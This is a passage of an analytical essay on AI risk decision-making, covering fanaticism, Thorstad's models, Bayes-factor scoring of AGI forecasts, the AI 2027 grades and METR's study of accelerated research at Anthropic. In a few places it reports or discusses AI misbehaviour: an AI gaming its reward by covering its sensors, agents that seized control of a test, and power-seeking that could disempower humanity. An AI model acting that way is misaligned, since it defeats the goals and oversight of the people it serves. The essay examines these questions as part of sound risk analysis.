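The obvious way to avoid fanaticism is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, recommends this however large the prize. According to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed the idea in 1714 to deal with the St Petersburg game, a coin-tossing game that almost always pays little although its expected payout is infinite. Monton argues that people who always maximise expected value can needlessly end up poor, or close to death, because they keep giving up what they have for chances that never succeed.

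Part of his case is that people live only once. The average benefit of a long shot shows up only over a very large number of tries, and nobody lives long enough to make that many. Wilkinson accepts this for selfish choices but not for moral ones, since many people make moral choices and their gambles can average out across the group. This reply works better for malaria than for extinction. The gambles of a thousand donors can average out if each funds a different long-shot vaccine, but a thousand donors to AI safety are all betting on whether the same catastrophe happens.

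The philosopher Martin Smith observes that people commonly ignore small risks in everyday life, though doing so is controversial as a rule for managing risk. One difficulty is where to draw the line. Another, which Barrington (2022) emphasises in *Deontological decision theory*, is that the result depends on how a person divides up the possibilities. Suppose a government ignores any chance below one in 100,000, and a safety programme would cut extinction risk by one in 10,000. The government should count that benefit. But if officials list twenty separate ways the programme might prevent extinction, each with a chance of one in 200,000, every item falls below the line and the government ignores the whole benefit, even though the programme is the same.

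Something similar happens when many people share the cost. If $1 billion cuts the risk by one in 10,000, a donor who gives $1,000 cuts it by roughly one in ten billion. If a million donors each ignore such a small chance, none of them will give, and together they will miss a chance that each thinks is too large to ignore. Kosonen avoids this by asking what donors can achieve together, and thinks their chance of preventing extinction is not negligible. She also concludes that a milder rule, which ignores only the very best and very worst extremes, would still leave extinction risk in the calculation.

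Some defenders of Bostrom's argument compare it to wearing a seat belt, which almost certainly makes no difference on any one drive. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees that wearing one isn't fanatical, but denies that this justifies arbitrarily large sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large benefit. Seat belts are cheap, and wearing them habitually noticeably lowers a driver's risk over a lifetime, so the comparison supports modest spending on small risks better than it supports putting them ahead of everything else.

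### When more danger makes safety worth less

The philosopher David Thorstad has a different objection, which applies even to people who maximise expected value. He argues that if existential risk is high and stays high, humanity's future is probably short, so saving it is worth much less than Bostrom thought.

In his simple model, every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and every century carries the same chance of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then a shrinking series:

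**v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r**

If *r* is 20%, the future is worth 4*v*, the value of four centuries. If people remove a tenth of this century's risk and leave the risk in later centuries unchanged, the chance of surviving this century rises from 80% to 82%. The value of the future then rises from 4*v* to 4.1*v*, a gain of a tenth of one century's value. In general, removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is worth *f* × *v*, so even removing all of it adds only the value of one century.

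If the value of each successive century rises in equal steps (*v*, 2*v*, 3*v* and so on), the gain becomes *f* × *v* ÷ *r*. Removing a tenth of the risk is then worth half a century when *r* is 20%, and fifty centuries when *r* is 0.2%. On this model, someone who thinks the risk is 100 times greater should value the same proportional cut 100 times less, whereas people who think the world is very dangerous usually conclude that reducing the danger should come first.

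Defenders of Bostrom's view reply that humanity is in a *time of perils*, a few dangerous decades or centuries after which the risk falls steeply. The table applies this assumption to the first version of the model, in which all centuries are equally valuable.

| What happens to the risk after this century | Value of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% |
| --- | --- |
| It stays at 20% per century | 0.1 centuries |
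| It falls to 1% | 2 centuries |
| It stays at 20% for nine more centuries, then falls to 0.01% | about 27 centuries |
| It falls to 0.01% at once | 200 centuries |

The last figure is 2,000 times the first, so the risk must fall a long way, and soon, for the gain to be astronomical. Superintelligence might lower the risk that much if people keep control of it and use it to prevent wars and pandemics. It might also help people invent weapons, so that each century brings a new danger. There is very little evidence for either outcome.

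A planner who is unsure whether the risk will fall to 0.01% or stay at 20% can weight each possibility by its probability. If they give the fall a 1% chance, they should value the cut at 0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 0.1, or about 2.1 centuries, nearly all of which comes from the possibility they think unlikely. Thorstad's opponents therefore only have to show that the time of perils is not too improbable, rather than that it is real, though this again makes the decision depend on an unlikely outcome.

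Thorstad's model barely affects the calculation for people now alive. Saving each of them costs $1,200 or $12,000 whether humanity lasts another century or another million, because the formula doesn't count anyone born later.

### Which average a decision needs

People who disagree about the risk by a factor of thousands still need one number for these calculations. Suppose a foundation equally trusts two advisers, one who puts the risk at 0.01% and another who puts it at 20%. The arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) of their estimates is about 10%, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 0.45%.

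The choice of risk estimate can decide what gets funded. Suppose $1 billion would remove a thousandth of the risk. If the risk is 10%, that lowers it by 0.01 percentage points and costs about $1,200 per living person saved, far less than malaria nets cost per life saved. If the risk is 0.45%, the cost rises to about $27,000 per life, and malaria nets save more lives for the same money.

The estimate in *Dissolving AI Risk*, a 2022 essay for a prize competition on whether a foundation's estimates of AI risk should change, depended on which average its author used. The author broke the route to catastrophe into steps and combined different people's estimates of each step, which gave a wide range of possible risks. About a third of these risks were below 1%, and about 8% were above 35%. The author summarized them with a version of the geometric mean, which gave 1.6%. The arithmetic mean was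 9.65%.

A critic objected to the geometric mean with an example in which a fair coin flip decides which of two biased coins to flip next. One lands heads 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time. The chance of heads on the second flip is 50%, which is the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean gives about 10% for heads and about 10% for tails, which don't add up to 100%.

The author had in fact averaged *odds* (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), which gives the right answer for this coin because the two cases are mirror images, but fails when they aren't. Suppose the chance of winning a bet is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, and the bet pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss. In 1,000 such bets, about 500 have a 1% chance and produce 5 wins, and the other 500 produce 245. The 250 wins bring in $20,000 and the 750 losses cost $15,000, a profit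 of $5 per bet. Someone using the arithmetic mean, 25%, would correctly take the bet. Someone using the geometric mean of the odds, which corresponds to a chance of about 9%, would wrongly turn it down.

As the critic accepted, taking the geometric mean of several people's odds can be a sensible way to pool their opinions when they look at the same evidence and differ because each judges it imperfectly. But once a foundation has assigned a probability to each possible level of risk, it needs the arithmetic mean to choose an action.

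For the two advisers, the answer depends on what "equally trusted" means. If the foundation thinks there is an even chance that each adviser has the right picture of the world, it should act on 10%. If it thinks both are guessing at the same quantity and the truth probably lies somewhere between their guesses, it might settle on a figure closer to 0.5%. The foundation has to judge which of these describes its advisers, because the choice can't be settled mathematically.

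The essay put more emphasis on the spread of possible risks than on either average, and the criticism doesn't remove that concern. If the risk is either negligible or very high, research that reveals which could be worth more than a programme designed for a moderate risk. The critic replied that this argument holds only if the spread comes from things the programme can't change. If the programme itself might turn a high-risk world into a low-risk one, it could be most valuable when the possible risks are furthest apart.

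### Are these probabilities tiny?

Much of the philosophy above concerns chances like one in a quadrillion, but the AI experts' median estimate for extinction by 2100 is 3%. Nobody needs a theory of fanaticism to take that seriously, since few people would board a plane if they had a 3% chance of dying on it.

One project changes the chance of catastrophe far less than that. In the cost-per-life table, spending $1 billion lowers it by something like one in 10,000 or one in 100,000. That is still roughly in the range of a person's yearly chance of dying on the road in a rich country, which governments spend heavily to reduce. Small probabilities become a philosophical problem mainly for individual donors, whose share of the effect is minute, and for arguments that need 10¹⁶ future lives to make a negligible chance matter.

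When people put the chance of catastrophe at several percent, the disagreement is mostly about whether the evidence supports such numbers. Thorstad also disputes that it does, in an argument that doesn't depend on his model of the future. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) examines the claim that AI systems with almost any goal will seek power, because power helps them achieve it. Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals. But money is useful to him too, and it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that to predict catastrophe, someone must show that AI systems would want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

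He grants that training can produce bad goals. In one well-known example, an AI that was supposed to water tomatoes was scored on how few dry ones it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. But such cases often involve very simple systems, and he thinks language models understand human values much better. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

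That exchange is weak evidence because Christiano worries about what models do when training rewards a high score, not what they say in conversation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not simple systems either, though gaining control of a test is far from disempowering humanity. If Thorstad persuades someone to lower their estimate of extinction risk from 3% to 0.1%, $1 billion would have to remove between 1/45 and 1/29 of that risk to match GiveWell's programmes, instead of about 1/1,000.

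## Can a forecast of superintelligence be shown to be wrong?

Thorstad and his opponents disagree about what goals future AI systems would have, which nobody can observe yet. Waiting to see whether a dated forecast comes true often won't settle the question, because many forecasts of superintelligence are compatible with whatever happens. A government that waits for the date also loses the chance to prepare.

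The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that a theory belongs to science only if it is *falsifiable*, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. "Superintelligence will come some day" fails this test, because even if it hasn't come by 3000, a believer can still say that it will. "Superintelligence will come by 2040" passes, but it can't be shown to be false until 2041. "Superintelligence has a 30% chance of coming by 2030" is compatible with either outcome, since a 30% chance means that superintelligence might come by then but probably won't.

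Popper knew that probability claims were a problem for his view that scientific claims must be falsifiable. A fair coin has about a one in a million chance of landing heads twenty times in a row, but neither that run nor a longer one would contradict the claim that the coin is fair. He proposed that scientists treat a probability claim as refuted if they can repeatedly produce results that it makes extremely improbable. This rule works for coins and for atoms, which physicists can observe by the billion, but it can't work for the arrival of superintelligence, which happens at most once.

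### Scoring a forecast that nobody can refute

A more modest question does have an answer: which of two forecasters gave the higher probability to what actually happened, and by how much? The *Bayes factor* measures this. It is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under another, and it tells a reader how far to shift their trust:

**new odds = old odds × Bayes factor**

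Suppose a believer gives superintelligence a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and a doubter gives it 5%. If it doesn't arrive by then, the Bayes factor is 0.95 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.36 in the doubter's favour, because the doubter gave that outcome 95% and the believer gave it 70%. A reader who initially trusted both equally should then put 58% on the doubter, only slightly more than half. If superintelligence does arrive, the factor is 0.30 ÷ 0.05, or 6 in the believer's favour, and the reader should put 86% on the believer.

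Each forecaster gets a separate logarithmic score, which is the logarithm (here in base 2) of the probability they gave to what happened. A perfect score is zero, and worse scores are more negative.

| Forecast | Score if the event does not happen | Score if it happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | −3.32 | −0.15 |
| 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 10% | −0.15 | −3.32 |

If the event doesn't happen, the person who said 90% scores 3.17 points lower than the person who said 10%. That gap is the base-2 logarithm of 9, the Bayes factor between them, so the two methods agree. The person who said 90% scored badly but might still have been right, because one in ten such events doesn't happen. A single outcome refutes a probability in Popper's sense only if the person said 100%, which would score minus infinity.

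Forecasters also can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. Someone who thinks an event has a 30% chance expects to score −0.88 by reporting 30%, −1.00 by reporting 50% and −1.10 by reporting 10%.

### Years in which nothing arrives

The same arithmetic shows how much people learn just by waiting. Take two simple models of when superintelligence will come. In the "short" model the median wait is 3 years, which means a chance of about 21% in each year. In the "long" model the median wait is 25 years, or about 2.7% a year. The chance that superintelligence still hasn't arrived after *t* years is:

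**short model: 0.5^(t ÷ 3)**

**long model: 0.5^(t ÷ 25)**

If someone starts with equal credence in both models, then after five years without superintelligence arriving, their credence in the short model should be 0.315 ÷ (0.315 + 0.871), or about 27%.

| Years without arrival | Chance of this under the short model | Chance of this under the long model | Bayes factor for the long model | Credence in the short model |
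| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 79% | 97% | 1.2 | 45% |
| 3 | 50% | 92% | 1.8 | 35% |
| 5 | 31% | 87% | 2.8 | 27% |
| 10 | 10% | 76% | 7.6 | 12% |
| 20 | 1% | 57% | 58 | 1.7% |

The short model becomes unlikely as years pass without superintelligence, but no number of such years refutes it. A person's initial confidence also matters for a long time. Someone who began 90% sure of the short model should still give it 77% after five such years and 54% after ten. Two people who start with different levels of confidence can therefore both reason correctly and still disagree after a decade about which model is better.

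The person who started with equal credence had a median wait of about 7.3 years. After five quiet years, their median wait is about 14.5 years, so their median date has moved more than a decade later. This shift follows from the arithmetic, though a critic might accuse them of postponing the date whenever superintelligence fails to arrive. Someone who keeps full confidence in the short model will instead say "about three years from now" every year, because that model's yearly chance is constant.

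Few real forecasts use a constant yearly chance. Many put most of the probability into a few years, which makes them easier to test. If a forecast gives an 80% chance of arrival within three years, three years without superintelligence produce a Bayes factor of 4.6 in favour of the long model over that forecast. The same three years produce a factor of 1.8 in favour of the long model over the short model above.

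Sceptics who say "not this century" should be tested the same way. Taken literally, their claim does very well by Popper's standard, because the arrival of superintelligence before 2100 would refute it. But most of them would presumably admit to some doubt. Suppose a sceptic gives superintelligence a 5% chance by 2100, with a constant chance each year. If we start with equal credence in the sceptic's forecast and the long model, five years without superintelligence raise our credence in the sceptic's forecast to only 53%, and ten years raise it to 57%. The continued absence of superintelligence is therefore a fair argument against someone who predicted it for 2027, but it barely supports the sceptic.

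Sceptics therefore also need claims that could be shown wrong sooner. Some economists have argued that extra research labour from AI would hardly speed up AI progress, because a shortage of computing power for experiments would limit it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that if METR has correctly measured a speed-up of about two times from AI labour, the strong version of this view is ruled out. He thinks the more plausible version was always that computing power would become a bottleneck later, and that this could still happen.

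Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that people with long timelines usually expect the obstacle to come between AI that can do AI research and AI that can do everything else. For instance, AI might struggle to get data in other fields. METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its report is no evidence against their view. That is correct, but it also means these sceptics can't yet claim any support from events. They could gain some by naming work they expect AI to fail at even after a company has automated its research.

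### What makes a forecast testable

A forecast needs a date, a definition and a probability to be testable. Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 has a date and a fairly demanding definition. But Redwood Research found it hard to tell what probability the company meant, although phrases such as "we expect" sound like more than 50%. Nobody can score the forecast without that number. Mowshowitz also gives no probability when he says he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to a superhuman researcher existed by the end of 2028. Redwood nonetheless expected events to clearly falsify Anthropic's prediction by the middle of 2027.

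Someone also has to judge whether a forecast has come true. If a company keeps its strongest AI for internal use, the public may not find out for months. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic before publishing their assessment, according to Mother Jones, but METR gets this access only because the company allows it.

More detail makes a forecast easier to test and less likely to be true. Lifland accepts this in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He remembers giving *AI 2027*'s specific account of its AI's goals perhaps a 10% or 20% chance, because any exact guess about an AI's goals will probably be wrong. This fits Popper's view that a good theory rules out a great deal and is therefore improbable. A policymaker who only wants to know whether to worry should pay more attention to the vaguer claim that AI might develop goals its makers didn't intend.

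The most useful tests are *leading indicators*, earlier events that are much more likely under one forecast than under its rival. Suppose a believer gives AI an 80% chance of passing some milestone by December 2027 and a sceptic gives it 20%. If AI misses the milestone, the Bayes factor is 0.80 ÷ 0.20, or 4 in the sceptic's favour. In the earlier example, it would take almost seven years of waiting to reach a Bayes factor of 4 in favour of the long model over the short one.

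Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research used an indicator of this sort in August 2025. He had found some arguments for very fast progress that year reasonably compelling. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, he wrote that such progress might have meant AI completing eight-hour tasks half the time by then, which hadn't happened. METR's time horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 the year before, so progress had sped up, but by less than he had considered possible. However, he gave the eight-hour figure in the same post that reported the miss. A figure published in January would have been a fairer test, because he would have chosen it before knowing the result.

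*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does better on this point. It grades another well-known forecast of AGI by 2027 and finds three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would become less important. The scorecard also lists in advance the evidence that would reverse each verdict, so readers can check the grading too.

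When two curves fit the past equally well, as titotal found with the original *AI 2027* model, researchers can hide some of the data and see which curve better predicts the hidden part. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this with four measures of AI ability, and three showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch credits the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This method compares curves on data from the recent past, so all of them could still fail later.

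### Slowdowns and successful warnings

Short-timeline forecasts usually depend on a condition, and if it fails, nobody can score them. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that in August 2026 the AI Futures Project's dates assumed companies would go as fast as technically feasible. Read strictly, that condition fails if one company holds a model back for an extra week of safety tests. The November forecast assumes only that there is no "substantial deliberate slowdown", which is harder to use as an excuse for a wrong forecast, though people could still argue about whether a six-week pause at one company is substantial.

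Forecasters can close most of this gap by saying beforehand how much delay a slowdown would cause. Someone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027 might say that a three-month pause across the industry would move its arrival to early 2028. If the pause happens and no such AI exists by 2030, the pause doesn't explain why the forecast was wrong.

A forecast that applies only if nobody slows development can also be correct yet look overconfident, because people are more likely to slow down when the danger looks close. Imagine 100 equally likely futures, in 60 of which superintelligence would arrive by 2029 if nobody slowed development. Governments see it coming and stop it in 30 of those 60, and they don't slow development in any of the other 40. The forecast can be scored only in the 70 futures without a slowdown, and superintelligence arrives in 30 of those, or 43%. A forecaster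 who said "60% if nobody slows down" would look overconfident, despite being right about what unrestrained development would do.

A warning can also prevent what it predicts. In the 1970s chemists warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans would destroy the ozone layer. Governments later restricted the gases, and the worst damage never came. The warning is still considered correct because scientists confirmed the intermediate steps by measuring the damaging chemistry in the atmosphere and watching a hole open over Antarctica.

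A forecast of AI takeover is hard to test without intermediate steps to observe. Suppose companies slow down and no takeover follows. A believer who thought the slowdown would work might have given this outcome a 95% chance, and a sceptic who saw no danger might have given it 99.9%. The Bayes factor is 1.05, so the outcome is almost no evidence of who was right. Better evidence would have to come from steps that people can observe safely, such as how often AI systems in tests try to take control of the computers they run on.

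### How *AI 2027* has scored

When Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025, they said their goal was predictive accuracy and planned to offer thousands of dollars in prizes for the best rival scenarios. In early 2026 they graded their predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026). They estimated how fast each measure had moved compared with the scenario, and put the overall pace at about 65% of what they had predicted.

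| What the scenario had for 2025 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the middle of the year, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of $18 billion at the leading company | About $20 billion at OpenAI |
| A valuation of $500 billion by June | OpenAI was worth that by October |
| A leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals | A lead of zero to two months |
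| AI's 80% time horizon rising along the central path of the model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |

The qualitative predictions mostly held up. Companies sold AI agents as personal assistants, but few people used them, while more specialised agents began to change how programmers work. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check, had found that events were about a month behind the scenario in autumn 2025, since everything predicted by August had happened by the end of September. The scenario came out in April, so about five months of predicted events took six months, roughly 0.83 times the predicted pace.

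Not every correct prediction deserves credit. In grading its predictions, the group admits that its description of how companies train AI to be helpful and honest was already true when *AI 2027* came out. If believers and sceptics all expected something, the Bayes factor is 1, and nobody should think better of either side when it happens. The revenue prediction is more impressive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey in which AI forecasters underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half, whereas *AI 2027* came close on the revenue of the top company. Both the scenario and the survey respondents were too optimistic about SWE-bench.

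The scenario goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 0.65 of the scenario's speed, that period would fall about 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, so it moved the estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

But the 0.65 depends on their choice to average within categories first, which they made because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. Across the 15 individual predictions, the mean is 0.75 and the median is 0.84. With 0.84, and without the later adjustment, the run would start around May 2027 and end in July 2028, almost a year earlier. Their reason for grouping the predictions is sensible, and the grouping made their own forecast look worse, which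 counts in their favour.

The prediction about how much AI speeds up software research scored only 17%, partly because the graders compared a new estimate for February 2026 with their old, unrevised estimate for April 2025. After the newsletter Second Thoughts discussed the score, one of the graders explained that they had mostly changed their minds about the starting level. To use invented numbers, suppose they had put the starting uplift at 1.3 and predicted 1.6, but later decided that it had started at 1.1 and reached 1.35. Uplift would have risen by 0.05 of the predicted 0.3 (17%) from the old starting point, but by 0.25 (83%) from the corrected one. The low score still counts against the original forecast, but it reflects a wrong starting estimate more than slow growth.

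Time horizon has a similar problem. In the original model, AI progressing at the scenario's speed should, by the end of 2026, complete tasks that take people about three working weeks, with an 80% success rate. In the newer model, a path built to match the scenario's speed reaches about a year by then. So if METR measured a horizon of two months, progress would be ahead of *AI 2027* by the original model and behind it by the newer one. Progress on METR's 80% time horizon was 1.04 times as fast as the original model's central path, but only 0.66 times as fast as a graph that the *AI 2027* group had shared, which contained an error. Naam compares the published *AI 2027* chart with real research tasks at OpenAI and finds it more than 100 times too high. He acknowledges that the group had expected real work to be harder than benchmarks, so his comparison is more a test of whether the chart describes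 real work than of whether it predicted METR's measurements.

The group graded the scenario again in August 2026 and put actual progress at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. In November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that, if METR was right, the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. This compares only one measure, which can be ahead of the scenario while the overall average is behind.

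### From 2028 to 2030 and back again

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates moved later for most of a year, then earlier for most of another. Up to April 2026, the table shows median dates for AGI, which the group defines the same way as top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI).

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | The models behind *AI 2027*, plus judgement |
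| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | For Lifland, corrections to the model and signs that AI was slowing some programmers down |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | For Lifland, mainly the new AI Futures Model of December 2025 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in METR's time horizon, and a lower bar for the automated coder |
| August 2026 | Superhuman researcher by the end of 2028 | Superhuman researcher in about 2030 | New methods based on uplift and revenue |
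| November 2026 | Superhuman researcher likely in 2027 | Superhuman researcher likely in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The Independent oversimplified the winter revision when it reported that the group now expected superintelligence in 2034. The AI Futures Project explained that this date came from the model's default display, which used Lifland's middle values, not Kokotajlo's. When a group publishes several people's dates, a model's raw output, and both a most likely year and a median, its critics and defenders can usually each find a number that supports their view.

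Someone who suspects that forecasters keep postponing the date has some evidence. In December 2022 Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027, four or five years away. In January 2026 it was December 2030, still almost five years away. But a forecast date should move later when AGI doesn't arrive, as the equal-credence example showed, and his earlier revisions moved the date closer. His 2018 forecast implied a median of about 2070, and by early 2020 this was about 2050. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021. Over the whole period both men have moved their dates decades closer, which someone trying to avoid being proved wrong would be unlikely to do.

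The forecasters' reasons for their revisions are a better guide than the direction of the revisions. The winter revision came largely from repairing the model, not from news about AI, and the repairs were right, though embarrassing. The reasons for the April revision are more mixed. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite newly tested AI models and a faster measured trend, which anyone can inspect. They also cite Kokotajlo's lower bar for the automated coder, set after Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. A lower bar brings the forecast date closer even without faster progress. He may be right to lower it, but outsiders can't tell how impressive the next model would have to be for him to lower it again, or how disappointing for him to raise it back.

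In November the evidence was dramatic enough to count against the group's own methods. Even the most aggressive version of its AI Futures Model had given the speed-up less than a 4% chance. If a rival model had given it a 40% chance, the evidence would favor the rival by a Bayes factor of at least 10.

Outsiders could check whether a forecaster updates soundly by tracking their probability for one fixed question, such as whether TED-AI will arrive before 2030. Sound forecasters can't predict the direction of their next revision, because if they expected to raise the probability next month, they should raise it today. Mowshowitz's complaint that people should have made these changes months earlier implies that November's revision was predictable. Outsiders could also check the size of the changes. If a well-calibrated forecaster starts at 50%, the squares of all their later changes should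 add up to 0.25 on average by the time the question is settled. Someone who goes from 50% to 20%, back to 50%, up to 80% and down to 50% again has already reached 0.36 and is no more certain than at the start. One forecaster might do this by bad luck, but someone who does it on many questions is reacting to noise. The AI Futures Project publishes enough detail for readers to try this check, though its announcements make it harder by switching between the automated coder, the superhuman researcher and TED-AI.

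People may also respond less to disappointing evidence than to exciting evidence. Tadepalli calls the reaction to METR's report "suspiciously asymmetric". He gives more weight than most to Google DeepMind's return to the front rank in late 2026, apparently without internal models as strong as its rivals'. If AI's help with research were already decisive, DeepMind should have fallen further behind. Opinion across the wider field has shifted together. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes how its host recorded a video on why experts' timelines had lengthened, but opinion reversed before he could publish it. The programmer Andrej Karpathy went from calling AI agents "slop" to calling them "alien tools" in two months. At least some of this shift is a reasonable response to better agents.

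In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that people should attend to what happens next rather than to past failed predictions. This is partly right for someone deciding whether to prepare, because past failures don't make 2027 any safer. But they are among the few guides to how much weight to give the next forecast.

The group's forecast for 2027 will be the one most open to being shown wrong. Suppose "likely" means a 70% chance of a superhuman researcher that year, and a sceptic puts the chance at 10%. If the year ends without one, and nobody has deliberately slowed down, the Bayes factor is 0.90 ÷ 0.30, or 3 in the sceptic's favour. If one arrives, it is 0.70 ÷ 0.10, or 7 in the group's favour. After a miss, the group should trust the November methods less, including the estimate of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's work, and give later dates with less confidence. If it instead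 announced that a superhuman researcher was now likely in 2028, on the same reasoning and with the same confidence, the critics would be justified in calling the forecast a moving target.

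## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

The forecasts for 2027 depend on a feedback loop in which AI helps researchers build better AI, which then helps them more. People can learn something about these forecasts now by looking for the start of that loop.

Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, asked Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo why their forecasts for the next few years differ so much. Erdil said the main reason was the feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development. In the strong form of this loop, better AI keeps getting more research out of the same chips and data, perhaps making ten years of progress in six months. Erdil puts the chance of this happening within three years at 10% to 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

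If AI is already speeding up its own development, companies that use it heavily in their research should be improving their models faster than they used to, and by more than extra chips can explain.

### Why METR's time horizon stopped helping

Until late 2026, outsiders mostly looked for a speed-up in METR's time horizon, the task length at which an AI's success rate falls to 50%, or to a stricter 80%. METR measures task length by timing human experts. No single test suits both the weak models of 2019 and the strong ones of 2025, so METR combined three and put all their tasks on this one scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that one test consists of 66 small programming steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, while another contains research problems on which most experts make some progress in eight hours.

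A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate used to measure it. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

The trend did get steeper. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, put growth at about ten times a year, up from about three times a year before 2024. This means doubling every 3.6 months instead of every 7.6. But the post didn't attribute the faster growth to AI systems doing AI research. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) took up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets, because a large budget is much harder to multiply by ten than a small one.

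METR measures AI progress by the length of task at which an AI fails half the time. In May 2026 it warned that its current set of tasks could not reliably measure lengths above 16 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least that. A reliable estimate requires plenty of tasks that the AI fails, and METR has few long ones. So the most popular measure of AI progress became unreliable at about the time when a feedback loop should have begun to affect it.

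### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

For its next attempt, METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's researchers saw test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently Anthropic trains its models, staff numbers, code output and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the researchers did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models. They therefore depended heavily on data that Anthropic chose to supply.

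The main result is that Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Anthropic therefore made about two years of progress, at its old rate, in one year.

Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave different results. The last column of this table uses METR's tentative estimate that AI caused 80% of the increase.

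| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier rate | Speed with only AI's share of the increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) | 1.7x |
| Lowest result | 1.1x | 1.1x |
| Highest result | 2.9x | 2.5x |
| Models from other laboratories included | 1.4x | 1.3x |

The calculation for the main estimate is:

**1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72**

The November forecasts for 2027 are based on this figure of 1.7. The other rows are rougher because METR did not estimate AI's share separately for each analysis. If causes other than AI added the same 0.18 in every case, AI's contribution would be only 1.2x with other laboratories included.

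METR is much more confident that Anthropic sped up than it is about the cause. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the change. But the 80% figure is tentative and applies to October 2026, and METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

The result also depends on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three that finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz concedes on thezvi that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace changed just once, with a jump at Claude Mythos. Anthropic's previous estimate, made before METR added the newest internal models, was 1.7x overall.

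METR gave several reasons it might have overstated the acceleration. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the index covers work a computer can grade, and that progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow. If its normal rate was 20% higher than METR's baseline, the acceleration would be about 1.6x instead of 1.9x. But Infobae notes that METR could have underestimated the acceleration if automating more research tasks speeds progress further.

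METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress within 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the 11 weeks, and it has little confidence in this conclusion.

Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be right, but METR also said that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret the redacted evidence.

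METR also reviewed the public risk report that Anthropic had issued in August and found that it "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This counts against the idea, which a cynic might suspect, that Anthropic wanted its progress to look fast because it was about to sell shares to the public.

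### How much faster would the researchers have to be?

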